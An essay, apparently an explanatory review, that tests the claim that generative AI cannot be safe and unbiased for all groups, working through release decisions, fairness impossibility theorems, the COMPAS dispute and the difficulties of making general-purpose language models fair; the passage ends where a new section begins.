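# Whether an AI system can be safe and unbiased for every group, and how to decide on its release

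## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The organisations that build them have to decide whether to let outsiders use them, and on what terms. The decision depends partly on what harm a system could do and who would suffer it. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice or help somebody write a phishing email, and it may serve speakers of one language well and speakers of another badly. Researchers usually call these two concerns "safety" and "bias". Release decisions would be simpler if a developer could resolve both for everyone the system will affect.

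Irene Solaiman wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. She states that "a system cannot be fully safe or unbiased for all groups of peoples". In the same sentence, she adds that no clear standard exists for when a system is safe enough for broad public release, and concludes that all affected parties need to discuss the matter further. The sentence can be read as an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

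The premise about safety and bias is a universal negative that covers every generative system anyone has built or will build. Solaiman offers neither a proof nor a citation for it. Elsewhere in the paper, she gives reasons to expect problems, though they fall well short of showing that no possible system could avoid them. Systems tend to perform unevenly when few perspectives go into their development. Religion, culture and personal belief shape what people regard as appropriate output, and a filter that blocks socially sensitive topics can block whole identity groups.

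The premise about standards describes institutions, which change. In 2023 Solaiman found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body with the job of writing one. By February 2026 this had changed somewhat. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework during 2025, and note that some company policies now include criteria for how much risk is acceptable. They also find no established mechanism for validating decisions about acceptable risk before a release. So a narrower version of the premise still holds. Criteria exist, many of them the developers' own, but nobody has the settled job of checking how developers apply them.

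In the conclusion, Solaiman urges developers to involve other disciplines and the communities their systems affect. She suggests a new third-party body to bring these groups together, and asks for interfaces that people without technical training can use to probe a model. She also distinguishes "responsible" from "safe". For her, a responsible release can mean one that meets every enforceable safeguard before and after the release date, which an organisation might achieve even if full safety is out of reach. Her claim therefore does not imply that nothing should be released.

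### Release and deployment

Bengio and colleagues use "model release" for making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems, and "deployment" for putting a system into operational use. The two often happen together, as when a company opens a chatbot to the public, but a model can be released without being deployed. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the learned numbers that make up the model, for download. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running it on one's own hardware takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Most people therefore can't practically use the released model until a company deploys it, for example through a website.

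The distinction matters here because harm mostly reaches people through deployment. Solaiman and colleagues credit that point to Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which critiques a California AI safety bill. Howard recommended that lawmakers regulate systems (a model plus the interface, filters and other software around it) rather than models alone.

For example, a chatbot once read out a news item saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, list this as a safety failure specific to children. A toy maker using the model would have to take the problem seriously, while a firm putting it into a news app for adults could ignore it. A developer who releases the model to everyone does not know which of these firms will use it. Developers know least about the groups their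 model will reach when they release it broadly to the public, which is the case Solaiman considers.

### "Safe" and "unbiased"

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, whereas many people take "safe" to mean free of all danger. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends partly on society's current values. A kitchen knife can be safe in this sense even though, like every product, it keeps some residual risk.

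A voice assistant can also be unsafe. Dinan and colleagues reproduce an exchange from an earlier study in which a participant, supposedly taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain, asks the assistant how many drinks they can have that evening. The assistant sets an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concludes that drinking until ten is fine, and the potential harm recorded for the exchange is death.

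Bias has a statistical meaning and a legal one. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe statistical bias as systematic distortion, unlike random error, which evens out over many cases. US courts look for decisions that treat a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, or practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Some bias is harmless, and Schwartz and colleagues describe some as deliberate and useful, as when an online shop tailors its suggestions to a customer's tastes.

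A chatbot shows harmful bias if, for example, it gives a worse answer to someone who asks a question in a regional dialect than to someone who asks the same question in standard English. Researchers had found bias that depends on the user's dialect by the time the first *International AI Safety Report* was published in 2025.

A system can be unbiased but dangerous, as the voice assistant would be if it mishandled the painkiller question for everyone who asked, whatever their accent or age. A system can also look safe on average but be harmful for one group. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and it gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the 98,000 who write in a major language and 5% of the 2,000 who write in a minor one. That makes 98 harmful answers in the first group and 100 in the second, or about 0.2% overall. The minor-language group makes up 2% of users but receives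 just over half of the harmful answers, and its members face fifty times the risk of everyone else.

Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. This definition doesn't take into account who is harmed, so the chatbot with the 0.2% average might well count as safe. Their review treats bias as a separate topic, which the 2025 edition covered and the 2026 edition left out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. ISO/IEC come closer to connecting safety with bias. Their procedure calls for estimating the risk to the affected user group, with attention to differences between user groups, and singles out consumers who face greater risk because of age, literacy, or physical or mental condition.

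A "group" here means people who share a trait such as race, sex, age, language, religion, disability or political view. Solaiman's sentence does not define the word, but it needs some limit. If any collection of people counted as a group, the claim would be trivially true of every imperfect system, because the people the system failed would form a group with a failure rate of 100%.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

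Solaiman might have meant any of several things by "cannot", and they differ a lot in strength.

One reason a goal can be impossible is that its demands contradict each other. Each demand may be reasonable on its own, but they cannot be met together, just as a flat triangle cannot have two right angles. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that certain fairness measures for risk scores conflict in this way, except in a few special cases. No amount of money or skill can remove a contradiction. But a proof covers only the measures it names, and someone who sees no value in one of the conflicting measures can drop it.

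The demands might instead be compatible but too numerous. Six traits with four values each yield 4,096 groups, so a model with a hundred common uses would need testing on more than 400,000 combinations of group and use, most of them with few people and little data. People also keep finding new uses for these systems, so the list is never complete. Dinan and colleagues warn that their safety tests can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none. This obstacle is a matter of degree, and cheaper testing or better models could reduce it.

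Another obstacle is that people disagree about what counts as safe or unbiased. Dinan and colleagues call the notion of safety ill-defined, because what people regard as safe language varies between cultures and individuals and changes over time. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which some cultures do not regard as inherently unsafe but which local laws may still restrict. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says that perceptions of bias also vary with culture, setting and use, and that the line between a harmful stereotype and accurate knowledge of the world is hard to draw. Where such disagreement is the obstacle, each group's standard may be achievable on its own. The difficulty is making one system meet all of them, and it eases if the system can behave differently for different people.

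"Cannot" may also mean only that risk never reaches zero. ISO/IEC hold this of all products, and Schwartz and colleagues state that zero risk of bias in an AI system is impossible. This reading is hard to dispute, but it gives a developer no reason to hold a system back, since shops routinely sell products with residual risk, such as ladders. It also leaves open how much risk is tolerable, and for whom.

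The difference affects what the proposed further discussion could achieve. Discussion cannot remove a contradiction between demands, but it can settle which one should give way. It is also an obvious way to agree on a tolerable level of risk. If the difficulty is the number of groups and uses, money for testing would probably help more than discussion. If people disagree about the target, discussion might reduce the disagreement or only show how large it is.

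Each meaning gets its own test further on:

| Meaning of "cannot" | Where the test comes |
|---|---|
| The demands contradict each other | Why measures of fairness conflict when groups differ |
| The demands are too many to meet in practice | Why general-purpose models are harder to make fair; How current models treat different groups, and what corrections cost |
| People disagree about the target | How far groups disagree about what is harmful; Whether one model can serve people who disagree |
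| Risk never reaches zero | When unequal risk between groups is acceptable |

### Counting errors in one group

Most of the usual measures of bias come from one small table of counts. Imagine a bank that uses a model to flag loan applicants as likely to default. It refuses the applicants whom the model flags and lends to the rest. For one group of 1,000 applicants, the invented counts are these:

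| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so refused | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged, so approved | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share the model flags among people for whom the outcome is false, 40 of 800, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share the model misses among people for whom the outcome is true, 80 of 200, or 40%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true, 120 of 160, or 75%.

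The 40 reliable applicants whom the bank turned away are 5% of everyone who would have repaid and 25% of everyone the bank refused. Both figures are correct, but a bank defending its model would quote the 5% and a critic would quote the 25%. Which kind of error matters more depends on the use. In lending, a false positive hurts the applicant and a false negative mostly hurts the bank. In cancer screening, a false negative can lead to the patient's death.

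Filling in the table requires knowing the true outcome for every cell, but the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The table also requires a yes-or-no outcome. When a language model writes a reference letter, an auditor can't count errors until someone decides what an error is, and people may disagree about that.

Fairness measures compare such figures between groups. *Demographic parity* holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. In this group 840 of 1,000 applicants get loans, so parity requires an approval rate of 84% in every other group, regardless of how many of its members would repay. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for criminal risk. She also cautions that fairness is a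 social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a tool that satisfies a given measure can still cause unfair harm, depending on how people use it.

*Calibration* is a property of the risk scores that many models give people. The user picks a cutoff, and a score above it counts as a flag. Chouldechova calls scores calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. For example, if 30 in 100 applicants with a certain score default in one group, then 30 in 100 with that score default in the others. Kleinberg and colleagues also require the score to equal the probability of the outcome, so that 30% of applicants with a score of 0.3 default in each group.

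Calibrated scores can still produce unequal positive predictive values. Suppose most flagged applicants from one town score just above the cutoff, and most of those from another town score far above it. A given score means the same chance of default in both towns, but flagged applicants from the second town are more likely to default.

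## Why measures of fairness conflict when groups differ

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in some places see the score when they decide on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black people. Its maker, then called Northpointe, rejected this. Both sides had calculated correctly but compared different measures.

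ProPublica compared error rates, treating scores of 5 and above as "high risk" and checking whether police arrested each defendant again within two years. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reports that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest had a high-risk score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Among white defendants with no new arrest, 349 of 1,488 had a high-risk score, or 23.5%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants (47.7%) than for black defendants (28.0%).

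Northpointe compared positive predictive values, the share of high-risk defendants whom the police arrested again. ProPublica's counts put this at about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones, so a high score indicated a similar chance of rearrest in both groups. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were also roughly calibrated. Some also thought the cutoff for high risk was too low, but Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff, including the higher one they preferred.

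### The identity behind the dispute

Take the bank's loan model again, with new numbers and two groups of 1,000 applicants. Half of group A would default, and a fifth of group B. The model catches 80% of the defaulters in each group (a false negative rate of 20%), and 80% of the people it flags in each group are real defaulters (a positive predictive value of 80%). The remaining numbers follow:

| | Group A | Group B |
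|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more defaulters to catch, so at the same positive predictive value it also has more mistaken flags, and these are spread over fewer reliable applicants.

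The same steps work for any numbers. In a group of N people with base rate p, the model correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false positive rate, FPR. This is Chouldechova's identity:

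FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or identifies no true positives.

The bank can move the gap to a different measure. If it sets the false positive rate at 5% in group A as well and keeps the positive predictive value at 80%, it can catch only 100 of A's 500 defaulters, so the false negative rate in A rises to 80%. If it instead sets both error rates at 20% in both groups, it flags 320 people in group B rather than 200, and half of those 320 would have repaid.

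In the Broward County data, the base rate of rearrest was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differ, an imperfect tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups cannot have equal error rates. The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap ProPublica found in false positive rates came from the base rates. If COMPAS had matched its overall positive predictive value of 62% and its overall false negative rate of 35% in each group, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

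None of this shows that COMPAS is fair. Long points out that the data record arrests, not the offences a court cares about. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A tool could then predict arrests equally well for everyone and still overstate how dangerous black defendants are.

### The same conflict in risk scores

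A cutoff turns ten scores into two labels, and one might hope that the conflict comes from this crude step. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that it does not. They worked with the scores themselves, read as probabilities, and considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, a score equals the probability of the outcome.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
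- *Balance for the positive class*: people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect, meaning the available information determines each person's outcome, or when the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a developer can satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though more informative scores may also exist.

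The conflict is hard to avoid by building a better model, because the theorem already assumes that whoever sets the scores knows the true probability for every combination of features. The theorem applies equally to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, which the loan example can illustrate. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Group A has 500 defaulters, so its scores must sum to 500. A perfect model would give each defaulter a score of 1 and everyone else 0. An imperfect model gives some of the total to reliable applicants, so the defaulters' scores fall short of 500 by the same amount. Group A has as many reliable applicants as defaulters, so the average score of a reliable applicant equals the average amount by which a defaulter's score falls short of 1. Group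 B has four times as many reliable applicants as defaulters, so its average shortfall is four times the average score of a reliable applicant. The balance conditions require both averages to be the same in the two groups, which is possible only if they are all zero, meaning the model predicts perfectly.

### What calibration leaves room for

Pleiss and colleagues then showed that a developer who insists on calibration can also equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate or some weighted sum of the two across groups, but equalising any two of these again requires perfect prediction.

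Equalizing even one kind of error can mean making the scores less accurate for one group. Suppose reliable applicants score 0.15 on average in group A and 0.10 in group B, and the bank wants these averages to match. If it can't improve the scores in A, it has to worsen those in B. Pleiss and colleagues' method is to replace the individual scores of a random half of group B with the group's base rate, 0.20. The average for B's reliable applicants rises to 0.15, and the scores stay calibrated. But the average shortfall of B's defaulters rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while in A it stays at 0.15, so the gap in the other kind of error grows.

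Nobody in group A gains from this levelling down, which achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off. Two people in group B with identical records can also get different scores because of a coin toss. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated solution produces fewer errors if the scores for the worse-served group cannot be improved.

Sometimes there is no solution. If reliable applicants in A averaged 0.25, the bank could discard every individual score in B and still reach only 0.20. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS, where they could not equalise false positives between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. On a dataset for predicting incomes above $50,000, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives widened. The adjustment did little harm only on a dataset for predicting heart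 disease, because middle-aged and older patients already had nearly equal weighted errors. In all three cases they could match both error rates, at least approximately, once they gave up calibration.

They suggest that a developer may do better to choose one of the two goals than to pursue a weak version of both. For COMPAS, they think the most useful change would be to improve predictions for black defendants by using more data or more informative features. This would reduce errors and narrow the gap.

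### Allowing small gaps

The theorems concern exact equality, which few auditors would insist on. If two groups have base rates of 30% and 25%, and the model again has a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both, the identity gives false positive rates of 8.6% and 6.7%. Many people would call a model with this gap of about two percentage points fair.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But they did not work out how near is near enough in practice, and nearly equal base rates are common.

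In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) tested how much the conflict eases when small gaps between groups are allowed. They rounded every rate to a whole percentage and had a computer list the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When these measures had to be equal across the groups, they counted 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. When the measures could differ by up to 10 percentage points, they counted 199,314. With a limit of 5 points, there were many solutions even when the base rates differed by almost 20 points. There were more solutions when base rates were near 50% than when they were low, so groups with base rates of 40% and 50% had more than groups with 10% and 20%.

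The reason for all this room is easy to see if we replace positive predictive value with accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct). If two groups have identical error rates, their accuracies differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by the gap between the false positive and false negative rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, the accuracies differ by 20% of 20 points, or 4 points. By Bell and colleagues' formula, three quarters of all possible pairs of error rates are compatible with 5-point tolerances at these base rates.

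They then used real data: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and a US survey of income, work and travel. These gave 16 prediction tasks and 32 pairings of a task with a trait such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select that would make all three measures nearly equal between the groups. At least 30% of the selections had to be errors, to mimic an imperfect model. The program found such a set for all but three pairings.

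The size of the selection mattered a good deal. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only selections of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. In the data on long travel times to work, where the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, any selection from 5% to 55% worked. The German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, was one of the failures.

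I would not read this as 29 fair models, however.

The program had access to the true outcomes before it chose, whereas a real model has only the features. Bell and colleagues do not explain how to find a fair model once they know one could exist.

A tolerance set in percentage points can also allow a large ratio between two groups' error rates. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 5%, and in both groups 80% of flags are still correct and 20% of true cases are still missed. The false positive rates are then 5% and about 1%. The model passes a 5-point test, yet it mistakenly flags reliable people in the first group almost five times as often as those in the second.

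### Calibrated scores with equal errors in the decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply calibration and equal error rates to different outputs, since the theorems apply both to the same one. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the scores, but equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions that someone makes with them.

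In the loan example, the bank could flag applicants so that both kinds of error rate are 20% in each group. In group A, 80% of the flagged applicants and 20% of the others would then default, compared with 50% and about 6% in group B. If the bank uses these percentages as scores (0.80 or 0.20 in group A, and 0.50 or 0.06 in group B), the scores are calibrated. A loan officer who refuses everyone scoring above 0.40 refuses exactly the flagged applicants, so the error rates are equal across the two groups.

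In general, calibrated scores can produce equal error rates across groups when, in every group, the people scored above the cutoff have an actual average risk above it and the people scored below it have an actual average risk below it. More informative data make this condition easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version of this method, with more than two scores per group, to COMPAS and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

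They also simulated a lender, using a US household survey with over 1,800 features. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without. Their method brought both rates to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. When sensitive features were left out of the data, a common practice, the approval rates fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, and the lender lost more.

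Kleinberg's theorem still holds, because the average scores of reliable applicants remain unequal (0.32 in group A and about 0.15 in group B). Chouldechova's theorem also holds, because a refused applicant had an 80% chance of defaulting in group A but only 50% in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar accept that the predictive values must differ between the groups.

### Which measures fit together

Defrance and De Bie (2023) mapped the combinations more fully. They took seven common measures for yes-or-no decisions and asked which sets can hold together for two groups with different base rates. All 21 pairs are possible. Of the 35 sets of three only five are, and no set of four is. The five differ a lot in usefulness, as some algebra shows:

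| Equal in both groups | What this requires or implies |
|---|---|
| Share flagged, false positive rate, false negative rate | The flags are no better than chance |
| False positive rate, false negative rate, accuracy | The two error rates must equal each other |
| False negative rate, positive predictive value, ratio of missed cases to mistaken flags | The equal ratio follows automatically |
| False positive rate, share of unflagged people with the outcome, ratio of missed cases to mistaken flags | The equal ratio follows automatically |
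| Positive predictive value, share of unflagged people with the outcome, accuracy | Being flagged and being passed over must be equally reliable |

The only set of three that contains demographic parity (an equal share flagged) is therefore useless in practice. Parity alone also forces errors when base rates differ. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a proof by Zhao and Gordon that under parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If the bank refuses 35% of applicants in both group A and group B, at least 15% of A will be defaulters it accepts, and at least 15% of B will be reliable people it refuses.

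### Whether every measure is a requirement of fairness

A conflict between measures is a moral dilemma only if each measure captures something that people are owed. Several philosophers deny that error rates do. In the best-known argument, a thought experiment by Brian Hedden, each person carries a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half.

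Suppose that, by luck, 80 of 100 people in the first room have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 have coins with a 25% chance, and that the second room has the reverse. The predictor will have wrongly predicted heads for about 57% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 8% of those in the second. Yet each prediction depends only on the person's own coin, not on their room. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, and that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria it might require.

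Long reaches a similar view by asking what makes a risk unfair. Any decision under uncertainty exposes people to mistakes, and the choice of cutoff reflects how bad the decision-maker thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and that a judge, unaware of this, detains everyone who scores 8. A black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The judge has in effect applied a lower cutoff to black defendants, which is why Long thinks calibration matters.

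In his view, unequal false positive rates are not evidence of such a double standard. For example, a teacher marks two classes with the same rubric, and 80% of the Bs in each class are deserved. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives two of them a B. In the second, 10 papers deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives four of them a B. The false positive rates are therefore 10% and 40%. To equalise them, the teacher would have to grade papers of the same apparent quality differently depending on the class.

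Long allows different cutoffs when a mistake harms one group more than another, and thinks mistaken pretrial detention may do more harm to black defendants. But this reason for different cutoffs doesn't depend on base rates. He adds that if the state gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing false positive rates would require a stricter cutoff for black recipients.

The objection also applies to Reich and Vijaykumar's lender. The loan officer uses one cutoff for everybody, but the method has already adjusted the scores separately for each group. Two applicants to whom the best available model assigns the same risk can therefore get different loan decisions because of their education.

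Long judges a procedure by what the decision-maker knows, which is the score, but a defendant who knows that they will not reoffend may care more about how the system treats people like them. Kleinberg and colleagues defend the balance conditions similarly, arguing that if harmless people in one group get higher scores on average, they have done nothing to warrant it. Neither view seems obviously wrong, and much of the disagreement is about which to adopt. The coin example is persuasive partly because people were assigned to the rooms at random. Racial groups differ in their arrest rates partly because of past injustice, though showing that equal error rates are the right remedy takes a further argument.

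Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how the predictions are used. They consider discrimination unfair if it leaves a socially significant group worse off. In one of their examples, a film service tells users how likely they are to enjoy a film, and the figures are accurate for women but not for men. Fairness requires calibration in this case because the inaccurate figures lead men to waste more evenings on films they don't enjoy. This can happen even if the error rates are equal, because watching a film one had a 10% chance of liking is worse, on average, than watching one with a 40% chance.

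In the other example from Loi and Heitz, a judge denies parole to prisoners labelled "high risk". The label is less reliable for one sex than the other, but its error rates are the same for both. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended. By that measure men and women fare equally well, so the label's unequal reliability, or lack of calibration, does not discriminate against either sex.

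Loi and Heitz's result depends on averaging the harm only over people who would not reoffend. In the loan example with equal error rates of 20%, the bank wrongly refuses 100 of the 1,000 people in group A and 160 of the 1,000 in group B, so group B is worse off if we average the harm over everyone in each group. Loi and Heitz grant that other models of harm might lead to other requirements, which tends to support their broader point that an argument from one case does not carry over to the next.

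Dai and Xiao would keep all the measures. They argue that each one expresses what some people mean by fairness, and that dropping one to restore consistency silences those people. They propose that developers set a tolerated gap for each measure and report them all. Long objects that this kind of pluralism postpones the hard question. A bank that would flag 320 applicants under one policy and 200 under another still has to pick a policy.

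### From the theorems to "unbiased for all groups"

If "unbiased" means equal on every standard measure, the theorems prove Solaiman's claim for a large class of systems. Any system that sorts people imperfectly into yes and no will fail some measure for some pair of groups with different base rates. Equality is even harder to achieve when it must hold for all groups. Bell and colleagues show that splitting groups further, for example by race and sex together, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and can increase it. A tolerance large enough for the difference between men and women may be too small for the largest difference among twenty subgroups.

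The theorems apply to generative systems when they sort people or requests, as when a language model screens job applications or a filter blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. If a larger share of one age group's requests really is dangerous, the filter cannot have the same error rates and the same positive predictive value for every age group. The theorems do not apply to a poem or a reference letter, because neither has a true outcome.

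Fairness measures can also conflict when they compare how much groups benefit. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) studied services for homeless households, using each household's estimated chance of leaving homelessness under each service. One standard of fairness is that groups gain equally over their worst option; another is that they fall equally short of their best. Suppose the best service beats the worst by 40 points for families with children and by 20 points for other households. If both groups gain 15 points, families are 25 points short of their best option and the others only 5. In the records of a real homelessness system, the actual allocation favoured households with children by one standard but not by the other. A chatbot that could help some groups more than others would raise the same problem.

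The theorems show that such a system wrongs someone only if we also assume that fairness requires the measure it fails in that particular use. Whether fairness requires equal error rates is seriously disputed. A developer who can explain which measure matters for a particular use, and why, has an answer to the charge of bias that the theorems do not undermine.

These results also allow low error rates for every group. If the positive predictive value in the loan example rises to 98% and the false negative rate falls to 2%, the false positive rate drops from 20% to 2% in group A and from 5% to 0.5% in group B. Reliable applicants in group A still face four times the risk of a false positive, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. But both groups would meet a rule limiting false positive rates to 3%.

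## Why general-purpose models are harder to make fair

A bank that wants a fair loan model knows what the model is for and roughly who will apply. It can pick one measure, such as equal false positive rates for women and men, and check the model against it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every use, because people will find uses the developer never listed. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that large language models therefore can't satisfy even one serious fairness measure. This claim is stronger than the theorems about conflicting measures, under which a developer can often satisfy one measure by giving up another.

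"The Impossibility of Fair LLMs" argues that each standard framework of fairness research either loses its meaning for a general-purpose model or would need an unmanageable amount of work. The amount of work is the weaker obstacle, because it shrinks as testing gets easier.

### Sensitive traits in free text

The simplest framework is to withhold the sensitive trait from the model. When married couples noticed that wives had much lower Apple Card credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs defended the card by saying that the bank did not base decisions on factors like gender.

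A bank can delete the gender column from a spreadsheet, but text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues imagine a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar. Replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also infer what a text leaves out. Anthis and colleagues cite tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models guessed personal traits from Reddit profiles.

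This step of the argument seems right, but unawareness (leaving out sensitive features) was never a good standard of fairness. In Reich and Vijaykumar's simulation of a lender, it lowered approval rates for both groups. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that dropping a feature, even one unrelated to group membership, can make the most accurate predictor fairer or less fair, depending on which other features remain.

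A developer might instead try to weaken the model's associations with a trait, but some uses need information that others should ignore. A lender may want gender kept out of its decisions, while a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every trait that some use should ignore would leave the model with little information to use. The developer would have to change the association only while the model does the task in question, and Anthis and colleagues think current methods, such as further training, cannot do this reliably.

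That objection applies to changes inside the model. A lender can also leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions afterwards. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a way to do this for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot see. The method adjusts the predictions to meet a chosen measure, such as demographic parity or equal error rates. The lender needs examples from its own task, with each person's true outcome and group. A language model can therefore be part of a fair lending process, but each new use needs its own correction.

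### Fairness to the people who write the pages

Search engines raise a question of fairness to producers, the people whose pages they list. The usual standard is that equally relevant pages get equal exposure. This standard still works when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because the user will visit one of them. If the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer with information it took from websites, and the user has no reason to open any of them. The websites then get equal exposure only because none of them gets any.

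Anthis and colleagues suggest counting the model's owner as another party, one that takes value from the producers. This complaint is serious, but it concerns how developers and writers divide the gains, so it adds little to the case that a model must be biased against some group of writers.

### No single population to test on

Every measure of group fairness is a rate in some population. For a tool that predicts reoffending, the obvious population is the defendants in a particular county. A language model has no obvious population, because its training text isn't a list of people and its users could be anyone. It can also be unclear what rate to aim for. If a user asks for pictures of chief executives, half of them could show women, or the share could match that of chief executives where the user lives. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) makes the target an explicit setting for image generators,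 so that a user or auditor can see it and change it, but somebody still has to choose it.

Anthis and colleagues also rely on Lechner and colleagues' proof that no nontrivial model is fair across all populations. The proof applies to any fixed rule that approves some applicants and refuses others. There could be a town with two groups of applicants where the rule approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. The approval rates would be 100% and 0%, so demographic parity would fail completely.

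A lending rule can also have unequal error rates in a similar town. In the simplest case, all the town's applicants would repay, but the rule wrongly refuses everyone from one group and rightly approves everyone from the other. The only rules with equal error rates in every town are those that treat everyone alike, those that never make a mistake, and those that are always wrong.

The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and two groups, which is hardly a weakness, since more groups only make fairness harder. Its other assumptions matter more. The rule must stay the same from town to town, and the population can be as unusual as the proof requires, unlike that of any town a real bank serves. The proof does not establish how unfair the rule would be in real towns. Lechner and colleagues also accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity.

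A designer might balance a system on data from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in another. A bank branch then uses the system on 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Whether the branch meets demographic parity depends on those 117 people, whom the designer has never seen.

Another of their theorems is closer to the case of a general-purpose model, which other companies build on. Suppose a developer releases processed data from which anyone can predict perfectly who would repay a loan and who would finish a degree. A malicious user could choose students with the loan predictor, or borrowers with the degree predictor. If the groups differ in their base rate for either outcome, at least one of these misuses must produce unequal error rates. An honest user would pick the right predictor and make no errors. So the theorem is a reason not to promise that a model will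 be fair however people use it, but it does not show that a well-meant use will be unfair.

### How groups multiply

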